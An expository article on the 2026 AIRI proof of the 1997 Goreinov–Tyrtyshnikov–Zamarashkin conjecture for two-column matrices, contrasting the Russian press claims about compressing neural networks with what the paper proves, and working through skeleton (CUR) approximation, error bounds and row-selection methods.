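# The AIRI result on rebuilding matrices from selected rows and columns, and what it means for faster neural networks

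## The June 2026 announcement and the paper behind it

The learned part of a neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices, and most of the computation in running the network is multiplying by them. One way to reduce the memory and computation a matrix needs is to keep a few of its rows and columns and approximate the rest from those. The accuracy of the approximation depends on which rows and columns are kept. In 1997 the mathematicians Sergei Goreinov, Eugene Tyrtyshnikov and Nickolai Zamarashkin conjectured that a choice of a certain quality always exists. *On the submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, a short paper by Sengupta and Pautov from April 2026, proved the conjecture for matrices with two columns and any number of rows. In June, Russian media reported the work as a way to speed up neural networks without loss of quality.

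### What the media reported

The Moscow newspaper *Izvestia* published two articles by Andrei Korshunov on 10 June 2026. The longer one, *В краткие строки* (a pun on "in short order" and "in short rows"), reports that the solution of a difficult mathematical problem would help to "compress" neural networks without loss of quality. The shorter one, *Решение математической задачи ускорит работу чат-ботов и роботов без интернета*, credits the idea to researchers at AIRI, an artificial intelligence institute in Moscow, and describes the problem as restoring large tables of data from key rows and columns.

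On 11 June the technology site Ferra.ru, in *В институте AIRI нашли способ ускорить работу нейросетей без потери качества* (2026), repeated the story. The Pskov news agency PAI made two items of it: *Российские учёные нашли способ сжимать нейросети без потери качества* (2026), on compression, and *ИИ-помощники и роботы смогут работать без интернета благодаря разработке российских учёных* (2026), on assistants that work offline. Both outlets credit *Izvestia*, so all of this coverage goes back to one newspaper. It contains several separate claims:

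- AIRI has a way to optimize neural networks without loss of quality. Korshunov and Ferra.ru put it in those terms. So does PAI's headline, but the text under it reads "without a substantial reduction" in quality, which is weaker.
- The method can make chatbots, search engines and recommendation services more efficient. Ferra.ru attributes this to Mikhail Pautov.
- It makes possible compact networks that run on a personal device with no connection to the internet. In PAI's account a smartphone would hold a simplified "frame" of a network that otherwise sits in the cloud, and the assistant could still answer questions, translate texts or suggest recipes.
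- Developers get mathematical guarantees that they can shrink large models considerably without a sharp drop in quality. This also comes from Pautov, as PAI reports him.

The coverage shifts between network size, running speed and training speed, which are different things. A smaller network takes up less memory but does not always run faster, and neither its size nor its running speed determines how long it takes to train. PAI writes about compression, Ferra.ru's headline refers to faster operation, and the web page title of Korshunov's longer article refers to Russian scientists having sped up the *training* of AI. Neither Ferra.ru nor PAI names a model or gives figures for the degree of compression, timing or loss of quality.

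PAI adds one more application, in which streaming services would choose films and music based on a small set of user profiles. This example fits the mathematics most directly, though it needs no neural network. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, a handful of well-chosen rows helps to fill in the others if tastes follow a few common patterns.

### What the paper contains

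Ferra.ru and PAI do not name the paper, but it is almost certainly Sengupta and Pautov's, which matches the details they report. Pautov speaks for the work in the coverage. The problem is about 30 years old, and Ferra.ru credits it to Tyrtyshnikov. Earlier work had settled only a "2 × 4" case, and the new result covers any number of rows.

Their paper has one theorem. If a real matrix has n rows and two perpendicular columns of length 1, then some two of its rows form a 2 × 2 block whose inverse has spectral norm at most √n. Roughly, this means the two rows are not too short and do not point in nearly the same direction. The proof is by induction on the number of rows. The paper then gives, for each n from 4 upwards, a matrix in which no pair of rows does better than √n, so the bound cannot be improved. The bibliography has three entries, all on matrices. The paper does not include a neural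 network, an algorithm or any measurement of speed.

The paper's only link to compression is a sentence in the conclusion, where Sengupta and Pautov note that the result gives an explicit upper bound on the error of "pseudoskeleton approximations" through two theorems in the 1997 paper. A pseudoskeleton approximation, or skeleton approximation for short, is the rebuilt table described in the news stories, so the connection journalists made has a basis in the paper. Whether it carries over to a trained network depends on how those two theorems measure the error.

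The technique dates back to at least 1995. Math-Net.Ru's *Tyrtyshnikov, Eugene Evgen'evich*, an author page in a database of Russian mathematics, lists a note on pseudoskeleton approximations by Goreinov, Zamarashkin and Tyrtyshnikov from that year and another paper by the three on the same subject from 1997. The new result in 2026 is a proof about how good a choice of two rows can be, so Ferra.ru's phrase "new mathematical method" is a poor description. Ferra.ru also attributes the conjecture to Tyrtyshnikov alone, leaving out two co-authors.

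Two further papers from 2026 address the theorem. *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses: the equality criterion* reuses the argument to study when the bound holds with equality. *Selecting 2 × 2 submatrices with optimally bounded inverses* studies the selection of the two rows.

### "2 × 4" and "an unlimited number of rows"

The matrix that news stories call "2 × 4" has four rows and two columns. The paper calls it 4 × 2 because mathematicians give the number of rows first. Nesterenko (2023), in *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, proved this case at Moscow State University. It is the smallest difficult case, since Sengupta and Pautov call the statement for three rows and two columns trivial.

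PAI correctly describes the advance as an extension to an unlimited number of rows, but readers new to the problem may not realize that the number of columns is still two. The theorem's n × 2 matrix is an auxiliary matrix derived from the table being compressed. Its number of columns equals the number of rows kept from the table, which is also the number of columns kept. The theorem therefore covers only copies built from two rows and two columns of the table, however wide the table is. For copies built from three or more of each, Sengupta and Pautov leave the conjecture open, except in the easy case where the auxiliary matrix has one more row than it has columns.

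### The institute and the people

AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, says its mission is "to create universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems". Its researchers also publish on subjects well outside AI.

*On the dependence of a fixed point on a parameter in (q1, q2)-quasimetric spaces* (Sengupta, 2025) lists the mathematician Richik Sengupta as a senior research scientist at AIRI and a researcher at Derzhavin Tambov State University. Sengupta's works listed in the MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, range from quasimetric spaces (where the distance from A to B may differ from the distance back) to quantum optimization and tensor networks in machine learning (*Richik Sengupta*).

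Mikhail Pautov is a senior researcher at AIRI and also works at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Pautov studies the reliability of neural networks, a field that regularly involves guarantees. In the lecture slides *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in machine learning"), Pautov (2025) presented a method from a 2022 joint paper for networks that sort inputs into classes. The method disturbs an input at random in some known way, such as a change of its parameters, and bounds the probability that the network's prediction moves far enough to change the class. The bound applies to a particular network's behaviour on a particular input. The 2026 theorem gives a guarantee about two rows of a matrix, and someone still has to derive from it a statement about what a network does.

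The same lecture ends with two problems Pautov sees in proofs about machine learning. The first is that their assumptions may not hold in practice. Experiments can check some of these assumptions, while others restrict the class of functions the theorem covers. The second is that the results tend to be narrow. Readers can fairly ask whether the 2026 theorem has the same problems.

Eugene Tyrtyshnikov is a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences and has worked on matrix computations since the early 1980s. Ivan Oseledets, a co-author of Pautov's 2022 paper, did a doctorate under Tyrtyshnikov, and the two have published together since at least 2005. This connection may be how a conjecture from numerical linear algebra reached people who study neural networks, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

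### A layer as a multiplication

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of learned numbers called the weight matrix. It then adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix multiplication.

For example, a weight matrix might have the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and receive the input (1, 2, 1). Each row produces one output, which is the sum of the row's entries multiplied by the matching entries of the input.

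- First row: 1·1 + 0·2 + 2·1 = 3
- Second row: 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 3
- Third row: 1·1 + 1·2 + 3·1 = 6

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs works the same way, with a million weights and a million multiplications for every input.

In the small example, the third output is the sum of the first two. This holds for any input, because the third row of the matrix is the sum of the first two rows. Only two of the three rows are independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other and the third can be computed from them. The number of independent rows is the rank of the matrix, which is 2 here. A matrix always has the same number of independent columns as independent rows. In this one, the third column is twice the first plus the second.

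Rank matters for compression because a matrix of rank k is the product of a tall matrix with k columns and a wide matrix with k rows. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix holds a million numbers, but if its rank is 50, the two factors hold only 50,000 each, or 100,000 in total. The number of multiplications also falls tenfold. The saving depends on k being small relative to the matrix's dimensions. For the 3 × 3 example of rank 2, the factors would hold 12 numbers, more than the original 9.

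### Singular values and the spectral norm

Exact rank is sensitive to small changes in a matrix. Raising the last entry of the example from 3 to 3.01 increases the rank from 2 to 3, although the layer does almost exactly what it did before. Trained weight matrices are full of such small irregularities, so their exact rank is usually as high as it can be. Singular values are more useful here because they measure how close a matrix is to one of lower rank.

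A matrix can stretch vectors in some directions and shrink them in others. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples the horizontal component of every vector and halves the vertical one, so it turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically from its center. Those two factors are its singular values, σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 0.5. For other matrices, the main directions of stretching may be tilted, but they are still at right angles to each other, and the singular values are still the factors along them. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

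For the altered 3 × 3 matrix, the singular values are about 4.12, 1.03 and 0.002. The last is nonzero because of the change from 3 to 3.01. A matrix of rank 2 can come within about 0.002 of this one in spectral norm, but no closer. If the layer used such a matrix instead, its output before the constants are added would shift by a vector at most about 0.002 times as long as the input.

The inverse of a square matrix recovers the input from the output, so wherever the matrix shrinks a vector, the inverse must stretch it back by the same factor. The spectral norm of the inverse is therefore 1 divided by the smallest singular value of the original matrix. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), this norm is 1/0.5 = 2, which is harmless.

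The rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) point in almost the same direction. The inverse of the matrix they form has rows (1, 0) and (−100, 100). Its spectral norm is about 141, and an error of 0.001 in the second output becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered input. Rebuilding a table from selected rows and columns also requires inverting a matrix, so a careless choice of rows and columns can magnify small errors until the copy is useless.

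### Orthonormal columns

The theorem concerns matrices with orthonormal columns, which means the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For example, a matrix could have the columns (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). The squares of the entries in each column add up to 1, so each column has length 1. Multiplying the columns entry by entry and adding the products gives ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, so they are at right angles. If U is a matrix with orthonormal columns and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged, then UᵀU is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

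Such a matrix preserves length. It turns (3, 4), of length 5, into (3.5, 3.5, −0.5, −0.5), whose length is also 5. Both its singular values are 1. But the block formed by rows one and two has no inverse, because both rows are (½, ½). Rows one and three, (½, ½) and (½, −½), form a block with both singular values equal to 1/√2, so the spectral norm of its inverse is √2, about 1.41. The theorem's bound for four rows is √4 = 2. Four of the six possible pairs of rows satisfy this bound, and the other two form blocks with no inverse.

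## How a matrix is rebuilt from some of its rows and columns

The 2026 theorem concerns matrices with orthonormal columns, which a layer's weight matrix almost never has. The theorem is connected to weight matrices through the error that arises when a few rows and columns of a matrix are used to approximate the rest.

Let A be a matrix with m rows and n columns. Choose k of the rows and k of the columns. The chosen columns form a tall m × k matrix C, the chosen rows form a wide k × n matrix R, and the entries where they cross form a k × k block G. If G has an inverse, the skeleton approximation of A is

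A ≈ C G⁻¹ R.

Mathematicians also call this a cross approximation or a CUR approximation, as *On maximum volume submatrices and cross approximation* (2019) notes. The U in "CUR" is the middle factor, here G⁻¹, and its columns need not be orthonormal.

When k = 1, the formula divides by a single entry, the one where the chosen row and column cross. Suppose that entry is 2. Any other entry we want to estimate shares its row with an entry of the chosen column, say 5, and its column with an entry of the chosen row, say 6. The estimate is 5 · 6 / 2 = 15. If the crossing entry were 0.002, a tiny error in it would greatly change the estimate. For larger k, the formula multiplies by the inverse of G instead of dividing by one entry.

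### Why the formula is exact at rank k

When the chosen rows and columns are placed first, A has four blocks: G at the top left, B to the right of G, D below G, and E at the bottom right. R is G and B side by side, and C is G on top of D. Suppose that A has rank k and that G has an inverse.

1. The rows of G are independent, so the k rows of R are independent too.
2. Since A has only k independent rows, each of its other rows is a combination of the rows of R. In matrix form, there is some X with D = XG and E = XB.
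3. The equation D = XG gives X = DG⁻¹.
4. Therefore E = DG⁻¹B.

The product C G⁻¹ R has DG⁻¹B in that corner, and its other three blocks are G, B and D because G⁻¹ cancels against G. The formula therefore recovers the whole matrix, including the corner that neither C nor R contains. *Perspectives on CUR Decompositions* (2019) gives the general condition that recovery is exact if and only if the crossing block has the same rank as A. This also covers choices of more than k rows or columns, where a generalized inverse replaces G⁻¹.

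If the rank of A is higher than k, the formula still reproduces the chosen rows and columns. The error is entirely in the corner block, where it equals E − DG⁻¹B.

### Storage and multiplications

The full matrix has mn entries, C has mk, and R has kn. The product CG⁻¹ is also an m × k matrix, so if it is computed once and stored in place of C and G⁻¹, the approximation takes k(m + n) numbers.

The number of multiplications falls in the same proportion, provided the layer does them in the right order. It first multiplies its input by R, which takes kn multiplications and yields a list of k numbers. It then multiplies that list by CG⁻¹, which takes mk more. If the factors were multiplied together first, the result would be an m × n matrix, and applying it to the input would again take mn multiplications.

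The approximation is smaller than the original only if k is less than mn/(m + n), which for a square matrix is half the number of rows.

### Comparison with the singular value decomposition

The standard alternative is the truncated singular value decomposition. In the full decomposition, A is a sum of rank-1 matrices σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the σᵢ are the singular values and the uᵢ and vᵢ are the left and right singular vectors. Each set of singular vectors consists of vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Truncation keeps the k terms with the largest singular values. The error then has spectral norm σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value left out, and no matrix of rank k is closer to A in this norm.

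Thanasis and Carson (2026), in *Error Analysis and Precision Selection for Mixed-Precision DEIM-CUR Decompositions*, point out that the truncated decomposition is also the best in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The truncated decomposition and the skeleton approximation both take k(m + n) numbers. At that size, a skeleton approximation can at best match the truncated decomposition on these two measures, so it must be chosen for other reasons.

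One reason to use actual rows and columns of A is that, as Thanasis and Carson note, they keep properties such as being mostly zeros or having no negative entries, which singular vectors generally lose. Sorensen and Embree (2014), in *A DEIM Induced CUR Factorization*, give an example with points in the plane, half from a long, thin distribution and half from a copy of it turned by 45 degrees. The two singular vectors must be at right angles, so they cannot follow both distributions. The two columns that their method selects are points from the data, and they represent it much better.

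Once the rows and columns are chosen, forming C and R requires looking at only those entries of A, while a singular value decomposition uses every entry. Choosing the rows and columns is the hard part. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 rows out of 1,000, and finding the rows and columns that give the smallest error is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that is efficient in every case.

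The first reason is fairly weak for neural networks, because a trained weight matrix is usually full of nonzero entries of both signs and so has little structure of this kind to preserve.

### A 4 × 4 example

The symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 5) has rank 2. Its third row is the sum of the first two, and its fourth is twice the first plus the second. Any two rows and any two columns of this matrix cross in an invertible block, so every choice recovers it exactly. (There is no saving at this size, since k(m + n) is 16, the same as mn.)

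Adding 0.01 to the entry in row 3, column 3 makes it 2.01 and raises the rank to 3. The third singular value is then about 0.0067, which is the smallest error in spectral norm that any rank-2 approximation can have.

The entries where rows 1 and 2 meet columns 1 and 2 form the identity matrix. The skeleton formula gives back the original rank-2 matrix, so the only error is the 0.01 in entry (3,3).

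Rows and columns 3 and 4 cross in the block with rows (2.01, 3) and (3, 5). Its determinant is 1.05, and its inverse has spectral norm of about 6.5. The formula is now correct in rows and columns 3 and 4, including the altered entry, but wrong in the opposite corner:

| Entry | True value | Skeleton approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| (1,2) and (2,1) | 0 | 0.019 | −0.019 |
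| (2,2) | 1 | 0.962 | 0.038 |

The largest error is almost four times the original disturbance. The error in spectral norm is about 0.048, compared with 0.01 for rows and columns 1 and 2.

The errors follow this pattern because, in the original matrix, row 1 equals row 4 minus row 3, and row 2 equals twice row 3 minus row 4. Row 3 therefore has a coefficient of −1 in row 1 and 2 in row 2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same coefficients apply to the columns, and a disturbance in entry (3,3) reaches entry (2,2) multiplied by about 2 · 2 = 4.

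Each pair of rows and columns does well when the disturbance lies outside its crossing block, so 1 and 2 are not always a better choice than 3 and 4. If the 0.01 is in entry (1,1) instead, rows and columns 3 and 4 leave a single error of 0.01, while rows and columns 1 and 2 produce one of about 0.040 in entry (4,4).

Rows and columns 2 and 4 are safer than either. The other two rows are combinations of rows 2 and 4 with coefficients of only ½ and −½, so a change of 0.01 in entry (2,2) or (4,4) causes errors of about 0.0025 elsewhere. A choice of rows is reliable when the remaining rows are combinations of the chosen rows with small coefficients.

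### How the inverse enters the error bound

The matrix with orthonormal columns appears when one tries to turn this observation into a guarantee. Let U be the m × k matrix whose columns are the first k left singular vectors of A. Its columns are orthonormal by construction. For a set I of k rows, let U_I be the block those rows form in U, and A_I the same rows of A. If U_I is invertible, the matrix

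U U_I⁻¹ A_I

is an approximation of A that uses only the chosen rows of A. The factor U U_I⁻¹ holds the coefficients that express every row of U in terms of the chosen ones, and the approximation applies the same coefficients to the rows of A. Sorensen and Embree bound its error by an argument that takes only a few lines. Below, double bars ‖ ‖ denote the spectral norm.

1. Let S be the matrix that picks out the rows in I, so that SA = A_I and SU = U_I. With P = U U_I⁻¹ S, the approximation is PA.
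2. P leaves U unchanged, because PU = U U_I⁻¹ U_I = U.
3. Split A into its truncated singular value decomposition UUᵀA and a remainder F. The remainder has spectral norm σₖ₊₁.
4. Since P leaves U unchanged, it also leaves UUᵀA unchanged. That part contributes no error, and A − PA = F − PF = (1 − P)F, where 1 stands for the identity matrix.
5. The error is therefore at most ‖1 − P‖ · σₖ₊₁.
6. It remains to show that ‖1 − P‖ = ‖U_I⁻¹‖.

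The matrix P is a projector, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. An orthogonal projector moves each point to the nearest point of a line or plane, so it never makes a vector longer. P is generally an oblique projector, which moves points along a slanted direction and can make a vector much longer.

For the last step, Mikhalev and Oseledets (2015), in *Rectangular maximum-volume submatrices and their applications*, use a form of these matrices that makes the equality visible. Put the chosen rows first, and let Z be the matrix of coefficients for the remaining rows. Then U U_I⁻¹ consists of the identity on top of Z, and its spectral norm is √(1 + ‖Z‖²). In 1 − P the chosen rows are zero, and the other rows consist of −Z next to an identity matrix, which again gives √(1 + ‖Z‖²). Finally, multiplication by U does not change lengths, so ‖U U_I⁻¹‖ = ‖U_I⁻¹‖. Together these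 give

‖A − U U_I⁻¹ A_I‖ ≤ ‖U_I⁻¹‖ · σₖ₊₁.

The choice of rows affects the factor ‖U_I⁻¹‖ but not σₖ₊₁, which depends only on the matrix and k. The 1997 conjecture states that some choice of rows keeps ‖U_I⁻¹‖ at or below the square root of the number of rows of U.

For example, suppose there are two rows and k = 1, and U is the single column (0.1, 0.995). Then ‖U_I⁻¹‖ is 10 if we keep the first row, because everything has to be recovered from the small component, and about 1.005 if we keep the second.

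In the 4 × 4 example, with the 0.01 back in entry (3,3), the bound and the true error of the row-based approximation compare as follows:

| Rows kept | ‖U_I⁻¹‖ | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.8 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.8 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The bound is the same for rows 1 and 2 as for rows 3 and 4, although the second pair gives more than twice the error. This is expected, because the bound doesn't depend on where the remainder F lies, and moving F would make rows 3 and 4 the better pair.

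The bound applies to any rows for which U_I is invertible, however they were chosen. The analysis uses the singular vectors, but choosing the rows doesn't necessarily require them. Thanasis and Carson also derive a version of the bound for approximate singular vectors, in which the error of the approximate decomposition replaces σₖ₊₁. Their analysis suggests that in many cases very low numerical precision is enough for computing the vectors and selecting the rows.

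### Rows and columns together

The approximation U U_I⁻¹ A_I contains rows of A but none of its columns, while a skeleton approximation contains both. The skeleton's error therefore depends on ‖U_I⁻¹‖ for the rows and on a matching factor for the columns, which comes from the right singular vectors. The middle matrix determines how these two factors combine.

Mikhalev and Oseledets prove that with k rows, k columns and G⁻¹ in the middle, the error is at most σₖ₊₁ times a factor for the rows times a factor for the columns. They choose the rows first, then choose the columns using only those rows.

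Sorensen and Embree get a sum instead of a product by using a different middle matrix. Their approximation first replaces each column of A with the nearest combination of the chosen columns, then replaces each row of the result with the nearest combination of the chosen rows. Both steps are orthogonal projections, so the second cannot magnify the error of the first, and the total error is at most the sum of the two factors times σₖ₊₁. However, computing this middle matrix requires all of A, while computing G⁻¹ requires only the crossing block. The approximation also no longer matches the chosen rows and columns exactly.

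For rows and columns 3 and 4 of the example, the error with G⁻¹ is about 0.048, just under the product bound of 0.050. With Sorensen and Embree's middle matrix, the error falls to about 0.021, below the sum bound of 0.037. The error with G⁻¹ exceeds the sum bound, so that bound does not apply to the plain skeleton formula. But Sorensen and Embree report that G⁻¹ usually gave very good approximations in their experiments.

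The error bounds to which Sengupta and Pautov tie their result are Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 of the 1997 paper, *A theory of pseudoskeleton approximations*. Its three authors also gave a pair of bounds on rows and columns together in a shorter note, Tyrtyshnikov, Goreinov and Zamarashkin's *Pseudo-Skeleton Approximations*. Write t(k, n) for the smallest number such that every n × k matrix with orthonormal columns has a k × k submatrix whose inverse has spectral norm at most t(k, n). Suppose A differs from some matrix of rank k by a remainder F of spectral norm at most ε. Then there are k rows, k columns and a middle matrix M with

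‖A − C M R‖ ≤ ε · (1 + (√t(k, m) + √t(k, n))²).

Here M is a modified inverse of the crossing block of the nearby matrix of rank k. It inverts the block's singular values above a threshold τ and sets the others to zero. Setting values to zero adds an error of up to τ · t(k, m) · t(k, n), and inverting values as small as τ can magnify the remainder to ε²/τ. Raising τ increases the first term and reduces the second, and the two are equal at τ = ε / √(t(k, m) · t(k, n)). Adding the remaining terms, ε, ε · t(k, m) and ε · t(k, n), gives the bound.

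This M depends on F, which Tyrtyshnikov and colleagues call prohibitive in practice because one usually knows only that such a remainder exists. Their other theorem allows a middle matrix computed from the crossing block G alone, but the bound grows by a further factor of √(1 + t(k, p)²), where p is the smaller of m and n. The dependence on F is less of a problem for a trained weight matrix, because every entry is available and a singular value decomposition provides F.

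Any upper limit on t(k, n) is enough to calculate these bounds, and for k = 2 the 2026 theorem gives a limit of √n. For two rows and two columns of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the error is at most about 127 times the smallest possible when M depends on F, 1,000 times under Mikhalev and Oseledets's bound for G⁻¹, and about 4,000 times when M is computed from G alone. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors in the small example were between 1.5 and about 7 times the smallest possible. Still, such a guarantee is useful only when σ₃ is very small compared with the matrix as a whole.

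All these bounds use the spectral norm, which suits a neural network layer because it limits how far the layer's output can shift. Another guarantee limits the error in each entry. If G has the largest determinant, in absolute value, of all k × k blocks in A, then no entry of C G⁻¹ R is off by more than (k + 1)σₖ₊₁. *On maximum volume submatrices and cross approximation* quotes this result from Goreinov and Tyrtyshnikov. The limit does not grow with the size of the matrix, but small errors can add up, so the spectral norm of the error in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can be up to 1,000 times the largest error in any entry.

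It also helps to take more rows or columns than the rank requires. When the numbers of rows and columns are equal, the block where they cross can be nearly singular, and *Accuracy and Stability of CUR decompositions with Oversampling* (2024) shows that adding rows or columns can make the approximation more accurate and more stable. In *On the existence of a close to optimal cross approximation*, Osinsky (2025) proves that, for large s, some choice of s rows and s columns gives a rank-r approximation whose error in the Frobenius norm is within a factor of about 1 + r/s of the best possible. Ten times as many rows and columns as the rank would bring the error to within roughly 10 percent of the optimum, but keeping them all in their original form would take ten times the storage.

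## The 1997 conjecture about choosing the rows

Extra rows and columns cost storage, so it matters how much a careful choice of exactly k rows can guarantee. Goreinov, Tyrtyshnikov and Zamarashkin proposed an answer, which mathematicians now call the Goreinov–Tyrtyshnikov–Zamarashkin (GTZ) conjecture:

*Every real n × k matrix U with orthonormal columns has k rows that form a block U_I with ‖U_I⁻¹‖ ≤ √n.*

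Equivalently, the smallest singular value of U_I is at least 1/√n. In the notation of the error bounds, the conjecture is t(k, n) ≤ √n. Tyrtyshnikov and colleagues also included it in their short note and said they knew of no counterexample.

### Why a bound without k is surprising

The conjecture is easy to prove for k = 1, where U is a single column with norm 1. The squares of its n entries add up to 1, so the largest square is at least 1/n, and keeping that row gives ‖U_I⁻¹‖ ≤ √n. If all the entries are equal, every row gives exactly √n, so the bound can't be lowered.

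For larger k, the same argument works for one direction at a time. Let x be any vector of length 1 with k entries. Then Ux also has length 1, so at least one of its n entries is 1/√n or more in absolute value. But which row gives that entry depends on x. The smallest singular value of U_I is the smallest length that U_I x can have, so the same k rows have to work for every x. If the conjecture is true, some choice of k rows makes the length of U_I x at least 1/√n for every x, which is the same bound as for a single direction. One would expect the bound to weaken as k grows, and all the bounds that mathematicians have proved for general k do.

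Nesterenko gave a geometric version in a 2024 paper, also titled *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*. The columns of U span a k-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and choosing k rows means choosing k of the n coordinate axes. The singular values of U_I are the cosines of the principal angles between U's subspace and the subspace spanned by the chosen axes. Under the conjecture, some choice of axes makes the largest of these angles at most arccos(1/√n). In three dimensions, the line through (1, 1, 1) makes an angle of 54.7 degrees with each axis, and no line makes a larger angle with its nearest axis. In 4,096 dimensions the limit is 89.1 degrees, so even the best choice of axes may be almost perpendicular to the subspace in some direction.

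### The guarantee from maximum volume

The standard guarantee for general k comes from determinants. The volume of a square block is the absolute value of its determinant. For two rows it is the area of the parallelogram they span, which is large when the rows are long and far from parallel. Maximum-volume selection picks the k rows with the largest volume, and it guarantees

‖U_I⁻¹‖ ≤ √(k(n − k) + 1).

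The proof uses the matrix Z of coefficients that express the remaining n − k rows in terms of the chosen ones.

1. By Cramer's rule, each entry of Z is, up to sign, a ratio of volumes. It compares the volume after exchanging one chosen row for one remaining row with the volume before.
2. No exchange can increase the largest volume, so every entry of Z lies between −1 and 1.
3. Z has k(n − k) entries, so their squares add up to at most k(n − k), and ‖Z‖² is no larger than that sum.
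4. Since ‖U_I⁻¹‖ = √(1 + ‖Z‖²), the bound follows.

A better analysis of the same method cannot improve this bound, because it is sharp for maximum-volume blocks, as Sun (2026) notes in *Selecting 2 × 2 submatrices with optimally bounded inverses*. One example is a k × k identity matrix on top of n − k rows whose entries are all 0.999. The top block has the largest volume, and every entry of Z is 0.999. Multiplying by a suitable k × k matrix makes the columns orthonormal without changing Z or which block has the largest volume, and ‖U_I⁻¹‖ is then within 0.1 percent of the bound. Volume is an imperfect guide because it is the product of all k singular values, while the norm of the inverse depends only on the smallest.

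For two columns, a computer can find the maximum by trying every pair of rows, about 8.4 million pairs when n = 4,096. For general k, finding the maximum is NP-hard.

This guarantee was only slightly better than the earlier one. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (Amsel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of open problems from a workshop at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, quotes a bound of √(k(n − k + 1)) from a 1992 paper by Hong and Pan. For 128 columns and 4,096 rows, the 1992 bound is 712.8, compared with 712.7 for the newer guarantee.

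### Averaging over all the blocks

Xu (2025), in *New Lower Bounds for the Minimum Singular Value in Matrix Selection*, obtained somewhat smaller bounds by a different method. Each block has a characteristic polynomial whose roots are the squares of its singular values. Xu averages these polynomials over all choices of k rows. The polynomials form an interlacing family, which ensures that at least one of them has a smallest root no smaller than that of the average. Without this property, the roots of the average can be unrelated to those of the individual polynomials.

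For two columns the average is easy to work out. The squared lengths of all the rows add up to 2, and the squared volumes of all the pairs add up to 1, so the average polynomial is

x² − (4/n)x + 2/(n(n − 1)).

Its smaller root is (2 − √(2(n − 2)/(n − 1)))/n, or about 0.586/n for large n. This gives a bound of about 1.31√n, compared with about 1.41√n from maximum volume. Hong and Pan had already proved this two-column bound, but their proof was longer.

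The table compares these guarantees with the conjecture.

| Columns k | Rows n | Maximum volume | Xu's bound | Conjecture, √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.24 | 2.18 | 2 (proved) |
| 2 | 4,096 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64 (proved) |
| 3 | 4,096 | 110.8 | 99.2 | 64 (open) |
| 128 | 4,096 | 712.7 | 712.7 | 64 (open) |

With two columns, the maximum-volume bound is √(2n − 3), which is always less than √2 times √n. The theorem of April 2026 therefore improves the older guarantee by a factor of at most 1.41, or at most 1.31 compared with Hong and Pan's two-column result. When k is larger but still much smaller than n, the proved bound is roughly √k times the conjectured one. For k = 128 that factor is 11, and Xu's general formula lowers the proved bound by only about 0.02.

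The gap widens when an approximation uses both rows and columns, because the bound for the skeleton formula with G⁻¹ multiplies the two factors. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and k = 128, the guaranteed error is about 508,000 times σ₁₂₉, and the conjecture would reduce it to 4,096 times σ₁₂₉. For k = 2, it would fall from 8,189 to 4,096 times σ₃. The two-column theorem therefore halves the error bound at best. Most of the conjecture's value lies in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

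Goreinov, Tyrtyshnikov and Zamarashkin (1997) proved in *A theory of pseudoskeleton approximations* that suitable rows and columns of an m × n matrix give an error of order √k(√m + √n) times the distance ε to a nearby matrix of rank k. They had a similar improvement in mind, since replacing the proved bound with t(k, n) ≤ √n would remove the factor √k.

### How programs choose the rows

Finding the largest volume takes too much computation for general k, so programs use faster rules. Most of these rules add one row at a time.

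| Method | Rule | Worst case for ‖U_I⁻¹‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Local volume swaps | Exchange a chosen row for another while this raises the volume by more than a factor of 1 + ε | √(1 + (1 + ε)²k(n − k)) |
| Column-pivoted QR | Add the row with the longest component at right angles to all rows chosen so far | Exponential in k |
| LU with partial pivoting | At step t, add the row that gives the largest volume in the first t columns | Exponential in k |
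| Bischof–Stewart pivoting | Add the row that least increases the sum of 1/σ² over the singular values σ of the chosen rows | √(k(n − k) + 1) |

Local swaps do almost as well as the true maximum in the worst case because the proof above only considers exchanging one row. A program can therefore stop once no single exchange increases the volume much, even if a different set of rows has a much larger volume. With a tolerance ε of 5 percent, the guarantee is at most 5 percent worse. Without any tolerance, the number of swaps may become very large. Damle (2026) points out in *Computing Strong Rank-Revealing Factorizations for Matrices with Orthonormal Rows* that the running time of the usual swapping algorithm may then no longer be polynomial in the size of the matrix.

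Column-pivoted QR is widely available in software and often works well. To select rows of U, programs apply it to Uᵀ, whose columns are the rows of U. Its known upper bounds grow exponentially with k, but until recently the matrices on which it was known to fail this badly did not come from a U with orthonormal columns. Amsel and colleagues therefore listed an open problem asking whether orthonormal columns prevent such failures.

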